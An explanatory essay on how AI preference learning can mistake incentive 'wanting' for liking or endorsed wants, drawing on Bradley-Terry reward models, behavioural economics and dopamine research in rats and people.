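# Wanting, liking and endorsement: which preference signal AI should learn from

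## What wanting, liking and endorsing are, and how machines learn preferences

Preference learning is the part of machine learning in which engineers infer what people value from data such as choices, viewing time, ratings or answers to questions, then build a system to serve those inferred values. Companies use it to rank social media feeds and train chat assistants. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes most AI systems deployed at scale as built on the assumption that a system that follows human preferences will also follow human values.

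The word "preference" covers several states of mind. People can want a thing without enjoying it, enjoy a thing they never pursue, and act on a want they would rather not have. A preference signal is the data that a learning system treats as evidence of what people value. The alignment target is what an AI system is meant to serve, such as a person's choices, pleasure or endorsed wants. A signal can be plentiful and accurate but still be evidence of something other than the intended target.

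### An evening of scrolling

A woman opens a video app in bed at eleven, meaning to watch for five minutes, and is still scrolling at half past twelve. The first few clips made her laugh, but she has enjoyed very little since. She has told friends more than once that she wishes she could drop the habit.

Each new thumbnail tugs at her attention and her thumb. This cue-triggered pull toward a reward, which depends on brain dopamine, is incentive salience. She also wants to be asleep, because she expects tomorrow to go better if she sleeps now, and a conscious wish for an outcome that one expects to be good is a considered desire. Felt liking is the pleasure a person consciously feels and can report. Hers was real at the third clip and nearly gone by the fortieth. If she thought the matter over, she would stand by her wish to sleep and disown the urge to keep swiping, which makes the wish to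 sleep an endorsed want: one that she approves of having and acting on after reflection. (The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire.)

These states usually occur together. The neuroscientist Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, holds that incentive salience normally accompanies conscious desire and makes it more urgent, though the two can occur separately. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, emphasises the connection more, and treats liking a goal and wanting it as different aspects of how the same reward systems control behaviour. If Rolls is right about ordinary life, choices are a decent guide to pleasure for most people most of the time, and designers could treat the scroller as an exception.

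Wanting and liking seem only loosely connected in social media use. In *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, Ihssen and Wadsley (2021) asked 240 young adults, mostly students at Durham University, about their urges to use such sites and their enjoyment of them. The two scores correlated at only 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Urges correlated at 0.57 with how often people checked their main account and at 0.63 with problematic use, while enjoyment correlated with these at 0.02 and −0.04. The 0.63 may be partly inflated because Ihssen and Wadsley adapted their questions on problematic use from the psychiatric criteria for addiction, which include craving. That problem applies less to the figure for checking, but this figure still relies on self-reports. An urge that someone can report on a questionnaire is also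 a conscious feeling, which is not quite what neuroscientists mean by incentive salience.

### The quotation marks

Incentive salience can operate without the person being aware of it. Neuroscientists write it as "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from ordinary desire, which they write without them. Similarly, "liking" is the hedonic reaction, a measurable positive response to a reward as it arrives, such as the lip-licking of human infants and rats in response to a sweet taste. It can occur with or without felt liking. These definitions let researchers study both processes through behaviour and physiology in animals that cannot describe what they feel, and the experiments on rats without dopamine depend on them.

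"Wanting" and considered desire also respond to different things. Considered desire draws on memory and on beliefs about what an action will bring. "Wanting" rises in short peaks when a cue appears or is vividly imagined, and hunger, stress or a drug can make the peak higher. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes addicted people who feel intense urges to take a drug, often despite a sincere desire to quit, and may no longer expect to like it much. The scroller's conflict is similar but far less intense, and nothing in her story shows that her brain has changed as theirs may have.

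### Four kinds of utility

Economists have a similar difficulty with the word "utility". Jeremy Bentham used it in 1789 to mean pleasure and pain. Modern economists infer utility from what people choose, and then use it to explain those choices. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) argued that economics needs both meanings. They called the weight an option carries in an actual choice decision utility, and how good or bad an outcome feels while it is happening experienced utility. They also distinguished predicted utility, a belief about how an outcome will feel, and remembered utility, a later judgement of how it felt.

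Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is equally willing to use either toaster. The toasters have the same decision utility but very different experienced utility, and someone who saw only his choices could not tell which one shocks him.

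People with sound memories make a milder version of the mistake. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues recount, 32 people each held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds as the water gradually warmed to 15°C, which is still unpleasant. The longer trial therefore included all the pain of the shorter one and more. When asked to choose which trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer. Of the 21 people whose reported pain fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial.

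Kahneman and colleagues explain this by saying that people remember an episode as roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one, almost regardless of duration. Colonoscopy patients in Toronto showed the same pattern. Their overall ratings of the procedure correlated at 0.67 with that average and at 0.03 with its duration. These episodes were short and purely unpleasant, and people were passive during them, so an evening of video clips may not follow the rule exactly. But anyone who asks users to rate a session afterwards is measuring remembered utility, and has to argue separately that it matches the experience.

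Berridge and Aldridge (2008), in *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, match the economists' terms to the psychological ones. They treat "wanting" as a form of decision utility, "liking" as the counterpart of experienced utility, and predicted utility as the expectation of liking, which people form largely from remembered utility. Considered desire is closest to predicted utility because it is a wish for what one expects to be good. It also contributes to decision utility, alongside "wanting".

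People can choose something they do not like in two different ways. First, they may predict badly. Kahneman and colleagues cite two experiments in which people had the same ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music repeatedly for a week, and could not predict whether they would come to like it more or less. Berridge and Aldridge consider a choice based on such an error mistaken but still rational, because the person chose what she expected to like best. They reserve "irrational" for the second kind of choice, in which decision utility exceeds predicted utility, so that someone pursues a thing out of proportion to how much she expects to like it. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, give a mechanism: a change in bodily state, such as a new appetite, can immediately raise the pull of a cue without changing remembered, predicted or experienced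 utility. Better information about the clips would help a user who mispredicts, but would do little for the woman in bed, who already has that information.

None of the four utilities corresponds to endorsement. Someone can predict that a pleasure will be intense, remember it fondly and still disapprove of wanting it. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this by applying their analysis where a separate value judgement has already made experienced utility a relevant standard. They do not adopt Bentham's view that pleasure and pain govern all human action.

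### Revealed preference and the comparison formula

A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what someone chooses. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, find this idea throughout the models that online platforms build of their users. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. She may have loved them and want more, or she may hope the host will move the bowl away. In their model, longer sessions do mean happier users if impulse plays no part in the decision to continue. The inference can fail when impulse carries the user to the next item before she has considered leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than derive from the model, that a person's actual preferences are those of her patient, far-sighted self.

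In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences obey a few axioms, a single utility function, which assigns each option a number, can represent them. The axioms require, among other things, that the person can rank any two options and that the rankings are never circular. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert argues that essentially none of the axioms hold for the human judgements used to train language models. These judgements drift over time, depend on framing and can be circular. Lambert also mentions two economists who doubted that preferences could be summed up this way. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different, and Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1984 that people have preferences about their preferences.

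Engineers need a number to train against all the same, and they usually get it from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. The model assigns each option a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose the scroller chooses each night between videos and a podcast, and picks videos on 75 nights out of 100. The formula matches her record if r(videos) − r(podcast) is about 1.10, because exp(−1.10) is about one third and 1/(1 + 1/3) is 0.75. Only the difference matters, so scores of 1.10 and 0 fit as well as 101.10 and 100. If she also picks the podcast over a book on 75 nights out of 100, the gap between videos and the book must be 2.20, and the model predicts that she will pick videos over the book 90 times in 100, which her actual choices could prove wrong.

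Engineers fit the model to a large set of comparisons by adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as the formula allows. When the options are a chat assistant's answers, a neural network computes the score r from the prompt and the answer. The result is a reward model, a function fitted to human data that scores outcomes or answers. Engineers then use it to train an AI system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists have long used the same formula, which they call the binary logit model of choice.

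Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the fitting procedure approximates the probabilities with which one option beats another in the data. If those probabilities have the Bradley–Terry form, and the family of score functions is rich enough, a fit on unlimited data reproduces them. If they don't have that form (for example, if the scroller in fact picks videos over the book only 60 times in 100), the fit gives the closest approximation the formula allows. The probabilities describe the comparison data, whatever process generated it.

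So choices alone define r. Suppose two other people have the scroller's record of 75 nights in 100. One is an enthusiast who enjoys videos more than podcasts. The other is a film student who gets little pleasure from the clips but thinks they serve her work, and would still think so however long she reflected. The formula gives all three people a gap of 1.10, though it reflects a pull in the scroller, liking in the enthusiast and an endorsed want in the student. More comparisons between videos and podcasts would not tell them apart if the proportions stayed the same. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour, starts from the same sort of record. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

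Pooling many people's comparisons does not solve the problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the resulting single score depends partly on whom the engineers sampled and how they combined the answers, so it is not a neutral measure of human preference.

### Four signals

Designers have some control over which state they capture because they choose what to record. Lambert describes interfaces where raters pick the better of two answers or call a tie, mark their preference on an eight-point scale that forces them to lean one way, give a thumbs up or down, or score a single answer from 1 to 5. A service can instead log engagement, such as clicks, session length and return visits. It can also ask people to think about what they value and report it, but Berridge cites evidence that people reporting their feelings sometimes construct an account of what they think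 they should feel.

The table pairs each of four common signals with the state designers usually assume it tracks. These pairings are hypotheses, and the cases that follow test them. The last column gives a rival explanation for the same data.

| Signal | State designers usually take it to track | What else could produce the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between options | Considered desire | "Wanting" set off by a cue |
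| Engagement | Felt liking | "Wanting" that continues after the pleasure has faded |
| Rating just after use | Felt liking | Memory of the most intense and the last moments |
| Considered statement | Endorsed want | An idea of what one ought to say |

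## Rats that like without wanting and want without liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical some brain cells use to signal to others, produced pleasure. The relevant cells lie in the midbrain and send fibres forward to the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum, two structures involved in motivation and movement. The neuroscientist Roy Wise proposed the best-known version of the pleasure theory. Berridge quotes him as writing that the brain translates dopamine signals into "hedonic messages we experience as pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'". If Wise was right, animals work for a reward because they enjoy it, and how hard they work is a fair measure of how much they enjoy it.

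Wise's evidence came from drugs that block dopamine receptors. Animals on these drugs gradually stop working for food, much as they do when the food stops coming. Wise inferred that the drugs had taken away the pleasure of the food. But the animals would behave the same way if they liked the food as much as ever and only wanted it less. A few researchers doubted Wise's interpretation early on. John Salamone pointed out that a moderate loss of dopamine often reduced how hard animals worked for food without reducing how much they ate, and Jaak Panksepp thought that dopamine energised the search for rewards. Berridge says he was mostly convinced by Wise until his own laboratory found a way to measure "liking" separately from pursuit.

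### The taste reactivity test

Parents can tell whether a baby likes a food by watching its face. Sweet tastes make newborns lick their lips and move their tongues rhythmically, and bitter ones make them gape, shake their heads and flail their arms. Apes, monkeys and rats make some of the same movements. In the taste reactivity test, an experimenter infuses a liquid into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube, then counts the positive and negative reactions. The rat does not have to approach the liquid, choose it or work for it, so the count should not depend on how motivated the rat is to get it.

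Blocking dopamine did not reduce the positive reactions to sugar, although it should have if dopamine caused pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues then used a neurotoxin to destroy the dopamine fibres. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the accumbens and dorsal striatum. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet their "liking" reactions to sugar solution were normal. Based on such results, Berridge and Robinson proposed in 1989 that dopamine is necessary for "wanting" rewards but not for "liking" them.

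Two further results suggest that the depleted rats' facial reactions still reflected how much they liked a taste, and were not just fixed movements left after the damage. After taste aversion training, the rats gaped and shook their heads at a sweet taste they had formerly "liked", so they could still learn a new value for a taste. Their positive reactions to a different sweet taste increased when they received a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded from a literature review and a new depletion study that dopamine is responsible neither for the pleasure of rewards nor for learning about them.

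Other researchers accept that dopamine depletion leaves pleasure intact but describe the loss differently. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (D'Aquila, 2024) reviews work by Salamone and others on rats with little dopamine in the accumbens. These rats shift towards options that take less effort, but still pick the larger reward when it takes no extra work. On this account, dopamine governs how much effort an animal will make. In other theories, it also helps the animal weigh benefits against drawbacks. All these accounts are consistent with a rat enjoying sugar that it will not make the effort to get.

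Raising dopamine produces the opposite pattern. When Berridge's group stimulated rats' dopamine systems with implanted electrodes, the rats ate intensely but showed no increase in "liking" reactions. Amphetamine, which releases dopamine, has a similar effect. In one kind of experiment, a rat learns that pressing a lever earns sugar and, separately, that a certain sound predicts sugar. The experimenter then stops delivering sugar, plays the sound for 30 seconds at a time and counts the lever presses. Rats usually press more while the sound is on, and injecting amphetamine into the accumbens makes this increase much larger. The drug does not increase pressing between sounds or during a sound unrelated to sugar, and it does not increase the facial reactions to sugar.

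The timing of the pressing in this experiment is hard to explain if dopamine simply makes animals more vigorous. The injection kept dopamine high for about an hour, so extra vigour should have shown up throughout the session. Instead, each surge of pressing died away within a minute or so of the sound ending, as we would expect if wanting depends on both a cue and the state of the brain.

### Small sites that raise "liking"

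Stimulating certain small sites in the brain increases "liking" reactions to sugar. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) describes one in the accumbens with a volume of about a cubic millimetre, less than a tenth of the whole structure. Injecting it with a drug that activates opioid receptors doubles or triples the number of these reactions. The brain's own cannabis-like chemicals also raise "liking" at an overlapping site. Another site lies in the back half of the ventral pallidum, the main structure to which the accumbens sends its output. Dopamine does not raise "liking" at any of these sites.

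At almost every other location in the accumbens, the same opioid drug increases eating as much as it does at the small site, but does not increase "liking". In one spot towards the back, it even reduces "liking" while the rats eat more. Both opioid sites also seem to be needed to raise "liking". If researchers block opioid receptors at one, stimulating the other no longer raises "liking", though stimulation in the accumbens still increases eating. Berridge suggests that intense pleasures may be rarer in life than intense desires partly because the circuitry for "liking" is small and easy to disrupt, whereas that for "wanting" is large and robust.

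A dose at either opioid site also doubles how much the rats eat, so these injections do not isolate pleasure. They show that the brain can increase "wanting" alone or "wanting" and "liking" together. The evidence for "liking" without "wanting" still comes from the rats that lost their dopamine.

### Whether the faces measure pleasure

The brainstem helps control these tongue movements, but they vary in ways that a simple reflex to sweetness would not. Hunger, fullness and learning that a taste is followed by illness all change them. Strong salt solution normally produces gapes, but rats that are short of sodium react to it as they do to sugar. In an experiment described in *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* (2014), rats stuck out their tongues more often as the sugar solution became stronger. Damage to the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the forebrain, reduced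 these movements at every concentration but did not change the aversive reactions.

So the faces reflect how the rat evaluates the taste, and that evaluation depends on the rat's needs and history as well as on the liquid. The faces do not show that a rat consciously feels anything. Inferring felt liking from "liking" depends on studies of people, who can report their pleasure.

A more awkward objection comes from another measure of how good a taste is. Rats drink in bursts of licks, and the bursts get longer as a sugar solution gets sweeter, so many researchers treat burst length as a sign of palatability. D'Aquila reviews several studies in which drugs that block D2-like dopamine receptors shortened the bursts. In one of them, the effect resembled that of diluting the sugar. On this measure, blocking dopamine does seem to blunt pleasure.

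Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015) reply in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* that a rat has to voluntarily approach a spout and keep drinking, so licking reflects motivation as well as pleasure. Infusing the liquid straight into the mouth removes that complication. The reply is reasonable, but if motivation affects every voluntary measure, the claim that dopamine leaves "liking" unchanged in rats rests on one kind of test, and much of that evidence comes from Berridge's laboratory. D'Aquila has a similar difficulty, since almost all the detailed data on how licking changes within a session come from his own laboratory.

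In *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* (2025), researchers taught rats an aversion to sugar, then infused it into their mouths while recording dopamine. The aversion suppressed the dopamine response to the sugar, and the response was lowest in the sessions where the rats moved about most in reaction to the taste. Dopamine activity therefore changes with how good or bad a taste is. This is compatible with the lesion results if the dopamine system receives the evaluation without producing it, because damaging the system would then leave the evaluation intact.

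### How a cue can change its pull overnight

In the experiments described so far, researchers altered the brain with toxins, electrodes or drugs. An ordinary bodily need can also change what an animal "wants", even before the animal has learned anything new. Berridge describes rats that got a mouthful of disgustingly salty water, about three times saltier than the ocean, each time a metal lever slid out of the wall. The rats soon learned to shrink from the lever and tried to get away from it.

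The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies lose sodium overnight. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been short of sodium before. When the lever next appeared, they jumped on it and licked and nibbled it as eagerly as if it predicted sugar. They had not tasted the salt water since losing sodium, and they had disliked it every time before.

This behaviour is a problem for a standard account of how animals learn the value of a cue. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, the value V of a situation s is the total reward that the learner expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

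V(s_t) = average of (r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …)

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how steeply later rewards lose weight. After each step the learner compares what it expected with what it got. The difference, called the prediction error, is

δ = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

and the learner adds a fraction of δ to V(s_t). Over many trials the errors shrink and V settles down. A rat that learned only in this way would have to taste the salt again, find it unexpectedly good and revise V. Until then it should go on avoiding the lever.

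Zhang and colleagues add a number, κ (kappa), that stands for the animal's current state compared with its state when it learned. They write the pull of a cue as

Ṽ(s_t) = f(r_t, κ) + γV(s_{t+1})

where f takes one of two forms:

f = κ r_t, or f = r_t + log κ

When κ is 1, both forms equal the ordinary learned value. A κ above 1 raises the pull of a cue for something good, and a κ below 1 lowers it. Each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of sodium affects cues for salt but not cues for sugar.

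The multiplying form is for cases where a reward becomes more or less attractive without changing from good to bad. Suppose one cue is always followed by a second, and the second by sugar with a reward value of 1.3, the figure Zhang and colleagues use in their simulations. Let γ be 0.9. No reward arrives with the first cue, so its pull is κ × 0 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. The second cue is followed directly by sugar, so its pull is κ × 1.3, which is 1.3 when κ is 1. If repeated doses of amphetamine make the rat's dopamine system more reactive and raise κ to 2, the first cue's pull stays at 1.17, but the second's doubles to 2.6. The model therefore predicts that the drug will mainly strengthen the pull of the cue closest to the reward.

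Zhang and colleagues describe training rats on the two cues, giving some of them binge-like doses of amphetamine, waiting a month and then recording from neurons in the ventral pallidum. In untreated rats the neurons responded most to the first cue, which gives the most new information about what is coming. In the treated rats the response shifted towards the second cue, and it shifted further if they also had amphetamine in their blood during the test. The response to the sugar itself did not change. The shift appeared the first time the rats met the cues in their new state, before they could have learned anything from the sugar.

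The additive form is for cases like the salt lever, where something bad becomes good. Suppose the salt water has a reward value of −1.3 and no later rewards matter. When κ is 1, log κ is 0, so the pull is −1.3 and the rat retreats. If the lack of sodium raises κ to 5, the natural logarithm of κ is about 1.61, so the pull becomes −1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31 and the rat approaches. Multiplying the reward by κ would instead give 5 × −1.3 = −6.5, making the lever more repellent than before.

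A negative κ in the multiplying form would also turn a bad taste into a good one, but it would reverse the ranking of the tastes. Suppose a weaker salt solution starts at −0.8 and the stronger one at −1.3. Multiplying both by −1 gives 0.8 and 1.3, so the worse solution becomes the better one. Adding 1.61 to both gives 0.81 and 0.31, which keeps the weaker solution ahead. Zhang and colleagues argue that real reversals are more like the additive case.

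In either form, the learned quantities r and V stay the same, and κ enters the calculation only when the cue appears. "Wanting" can therefore change without new learning. The rat still remembers the salt as disgusting, but its brain recalculates the pull of the lever from that memory and its present need. In the model, the lever would become repellent again once the rat had enough sodium, and the rat would not have to unlearn anything.

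Natural differences between rats also suggest that how attractive a cue is can be separate from what it predicts. When a lever appears shortly before food arrives, some rats learn to rush to the lever and gnaw it, while others learn to go to the tray where the food will appear. Berridge and colleagues point out that the lever predicts the food equally well for both groups, but only the first treats it almost as if it were food.

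The model is quite flexible because Zhang and colleagues let the choice between adding and multiplying depend on the situation. Someone applying it to a new case therefore has to decide in advance whether the value will change sign. The salt experiments separate "wanting" from learning but, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, not from "liking", because a lack of sodium increases both "wanting" and "liking".

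Other models can also produce the change. A learner with a detailed internal map of the world could work out that salt is now worth having, and Zhang and colleagues mention one such proposal, in which the animal would not need to taste the salt again. They doubt that it fits the timing, since a stable map of goals should not lose its effect each time a cue disappears. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) presents a different model that combines ordinary reinforcement learning with a measure of how far the body is from its ideal state.

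It is also unclear how much of salt appetite depends on dopamine. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) recorded dopamine neurons while rats tasted salt water. Activity fell below its usual level when the rats had enough sodium, but when they were short of sodium it rose higher than it did for sugar. Yet when the team blocked dopamine receptors in the accumbens of six rats, the rats drank as much salt water as before, though less plain water. Verharen and colleagues limit their conclusion to salt that rats can drink without effort. They did not test whether rats would seek out a cue for salt, which is what the theory of incentive salience is mainly about. Their result still shows that an animal can act on a strong appetite without dopamine signalling in the accumbens.

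### Incentive-sensitisation theory

A lack of sodium passes once the animal finds salt, but some drugs can change a rat's dopamine system for months or years. In the 1980s, researchers found that repeated, intermittent doses of drugs such as amphetamine and cocaine can make the system respond more strongly to the next dose, a change called sensitisation.

At first, sensitisation seemed to have little to do with addiction. If dopamine caused pleasure, a sensitised user would enjoy each dose more and could take less, which is not how addiction works. Robinson and Berridge later had reason to think that dopamine causes "wanting" instead. Their incentive-sensitisation theory, published in 1993, holds that repeated drug use leaves some people with a lastingly over-reactive dopamine system, which magnifies the pull of drug cues. Their "wanting" can then grow while their "liking" stays the same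 or declines. In the κ model, the drug has raised κ for its own cues and left it high.

A sensitised system overreacts only to particular triggers, such as the sight of a drug or the place where someone used to take it. That would explain why people can relapse long after withdrawal is over. The theory covers only people who become sensitised, and susceptibility varies with genes, sex, hormones and past stress. Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and accept that many people take drugs for pleasure, to fit in or to relieve distress.

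According to the main rival theory, addicted people take drugs mostly to escape withdrawal and other bad feelings. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do. They object that relieving distress should then end the addiction, but people often relapse when they are not in distress. They add that people can become addicted to cocaine, which causes fairly mild withdrawal. They also suggest that withdrawal may make drug cues more attractive, in which case the two explanations would overlap.

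### Rats that seek out an electrified rod

The rats in the sugar experiments also "liked" what they pursued. To see how far "wanting" could go without "liking", Berridge's laboratory tried to make rats "want" something painful. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used a virus to make neurons in a rat's central amygdala sensitive to light, so that a laser could switch them on through an implanted optical fibre. The central amygdala receives dopamine and takes part in both reward and fear.

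They first tested the method on ordinary rewards. Rats could poke their noses into one hole for sugar or another for an infusion of cocaine. The rats went almost entirely for whichever reward came with the laser, choosing it 87 per cent of the time by the fourth day. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to light, chose the two rewards about equally.

Other rats went into a chamber with a metal rod sticking out of one wall. The rod shocked any rat that touched it, and the laser came on whenever a rat was within two centimetres. Control rats touched the rod once or twice, then kept as far away as they could. Many kicked bedding towards it, as rats do with a threat. Rats with the working laser took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each one and came back within seconds or minutes, and most of them chewed the rod.

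Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment to find out which neurons were responsible. In one group of rats the laser activated central amygdala neurons of every type, and in another only those with D1 dopamine receptors. Sessions lasted 20 minutes or until a rat had taken 20 shocks. The rod took up about 2 per cent of the floor, so it was easy to avoid. Over the first three days the two groups averaged 13.9 and 14.5 shocks a session, against 1.75 in the controls. When the laser activated either of two other types of neuron, rats avoided the rod much as the controls did.

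On the fourth day the researchers left the laser off and the rod electrified. Contacts dropped to 3.0 in the first group and 2.1 in the second. On the fifth day the laser was on again, and contacts rose to 11.2 and 11.5. Three days at the rod had therefore left the rats with little lasting attraction to it. The state of their brains at the time drew them back, much as a lack of sodium drew other rats to the salt lever.

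The researchers also hid the rod behind an opaque barrier the size of a shoebox, placed across the chamber. Each time a rat climbed over and touched the rod, an experimenter lifted the rat back to the safe side. Per session, the two groups still averaged 12.4 and 9.9 crossings that ended in a shock, while the controls averaged 1.4. A rat that merely failed to notice danger would have had no reason to keep climbing over.

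### The laser or the rod

The rats may have come for the laser and put up with the shocks, so both research teams let rats switch on the laser themselves in a chamber with no rod. The rats did this by touching a spout or, in some of the later tests, poking their noses into a hole. In the 2020 study, 22 of 29 rats made little effort to switch it on. The later results were less clear. Both of Nguyen and Berridge's main groups worked for the laser on average, and some rats switched it on hundreds of times in a session, but seven of the 19 rats tested in the first group and four of the 16 in the second would not work for it at all.

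The 11 rats that did not work for the laser are the best evidence that it was not the main attraction. During the first three days, they averaged 14.5 shocks a session in the first group and 13.8 in the second, while the rats that did work for the laser averaged 16.9 and 17.1. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the groups were very small, and the gap was in the same direction in both groups on the first three days, on the fifth day and at the barrier. The laser probably added to the appeal for the rats that found it rewarding, but that cannot easily explain why the others took so many shocks.

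The chamber's layout gives another reason to doubt that the rats came for the laser. A rat could keep the laser on by sitting just under two centimetres from the rod, without touching it. None of the rats only sat there, though they spent between a third and 44 per cent of the session in this zone.

The results with the dummy rod are harder to interpret. It looked like the real one and came with the laser but gave no shock, and the rats touched it no more than the controls did. Nguyen and Berridge conclude that the shocks helped to make the real rod attractive. Yet both groups touched the dummy 18 to 20 times in the test, more often than they touched the electrified rod. This could also mean that rats readily explore any metal rod and that the laser only made the shocks less of a deterrent. However, the chewing and the repeated climbing over the barrier suggest a stronger attraction than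 exploration. The rats also poked their noses into holes to hear a sound that had accompanied the rod, but the sound had always accompanied the laser too, so they could have been seeking either one.

The dummy rod result is also hard to fit to the κ model. If the laser added to a cue's value, it should have made a neutral rod attractive, and if it multiplied that value, it should have made a painful rod more repellent. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the laser creates a strong motivation only when something else, whether sugar, cocaine or a moderate shock, activates the brain's motivational circuits at the same moment. This would account for the results, but it does not yet explain why a shock from the rod leads to attraction when other shocks lead to fear.

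### Absent "liking" or altered pain

The central amygdala also helps to regulate pain, so the laser might have made the shocks hurt less. The rats' flinches suggest that the shocks still hurt, but a paw can jerk away by reflex even when pain is much less unpleasant. Nguyen and Berridge also point out that the rats retreated swiftly when the laser was off, as though they already knew that the rod was nasty. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in the 2020 study every rat touched the rod at least once on the day without the laser, and they almost entirely stopped chewing it after the first shock. If the laser had been dulling the pain, a first shock at full strength would have had the same effect.

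A different test in the 2020 study gives better evidence that the laser didn't dull pain or make shocks pleasant. Warlow and colleagues played a tone followed by a shock through the floor that the rats could not escape, and switched on the laser during both. When they later played the tone without the shock, the rats froze for longer if the laser was on. The rats also avoided a smell from the chamber where the shocks had happened, while control rats did not. If the laser had dulled pain or made shocks pleasant, it should have weakened this fear. The comparison isn't perfect, because the floor shocks were stronger than those from the rod and the rats had no control over them. Warlow and colleagues also acknowledge that the laser may have numbed the mouths of a few rats that chewed the rod for a long time.

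The researchers call the shock-rod experiment perhaps the strongest demonstration so far of "wanting" in the complete absence of "liking". "Complete" is too strong, because nobody has a measure of "liking" for a metal rod comparable to the facial reactions to sugar. The nearest evidence comes from an earlier study, in which the same kind of stimulation made rats pursue sugar harder without increasing those reactions. Most likely, the rod hurt and the rats "wanted" it without "liking" it, with the pain somewhat dulled in a few of them.

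The rats probably "wanted" the rod, not the shock. They hovered and sniffed rather than throwing themselves at it, and some seemed to hold a paw back for a moment before it got too close. Warlow and colleagues therefore distinguish wanting an object that hurts from wanting to be hurt. That distinction is lost in a count of contacts, so a system that learned the rats' preferences from the count alone could infer that they valued electric shocks.

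## Whether wanting and liking come apart in people

Unlike rats, people can say how much they want something and how much they enjoy it. But researchers cannot destroy a volunteer's dopamine fibres or aim a laser at her amygdala, so the human evidence comes from single doses of drugs, from patients with Parkinson's disease and from people with addictions. Much of it rests on ratings, which may not measure what neuroscientists mean by "wanting" and "liking".

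### Lowering dopamine

In the early 1970s, researchers gave dopamine-blocking drugs to people who used amphetamine, and they reported less of a high. This seemed to support the theory that dopamine produces pleasure. But according to Liggins, Pihl and colleagues (2012), in *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood*, most later studies did not find that lowering dopamine makes drugs less enjoyable.

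Their laboratory at McGill University ran several studies of this kind. In some, people worked for drugs or money on a schedule where each reward required more effort than the last, and the researchers recorded when they gave up. Lowering their dopamine made them give up sooner. In another study, lowering dopamine weakened people's tendency to respond preferentially to reward cues. Pleasure did not decrease in either case. Robinson and Berridge also cite studies in which people with suppressed dopamine said they wanted drugs or other rewards less but liked them as much as before.

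Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, so its patients are the nearest human counterpart to the dopamine-depleted rats. Robinson and Berridge describe patients who gave normal liking ratings to sugar and to chocolate or vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about these and other rewards. The comparison with the rats is imperfect because patients still have some dopamine. But both results suggest that an individual who makes little effort to get a sweet taste can still enjoy it.

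### Raising dopamine

If dopamine produced pleasure, raising it should make people feel better. Amphetamine does lift mood, but it increases several brain chemicals at once, so Liggins and colleagues used L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine. They gave three groups of 16 healthy volunteers either a placebo or one of two doses. The volunteers filled in a mood questionnaire before taking the capsules and three times in the next three hours. Neither dose changed positive mood, though the larger one caused mild nausea.

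The groups were small, but a larger trial would probably not have supported the pleasure theory. The biggest difference was on a scale from tired to energetic, where the people on L-DOPA moved towards tired. Liggins and colleagues also list 21 earlier results for drugs that raise or imitate dopamine fairly selectively. None showed an improvement in positive mood, and four showed a decline. However, most of these experiments, including their own, measured general mood in volunteers who had been given nothing to enjoy, so they cannot show whether L-DOPA makes something like a milkshake taste better.

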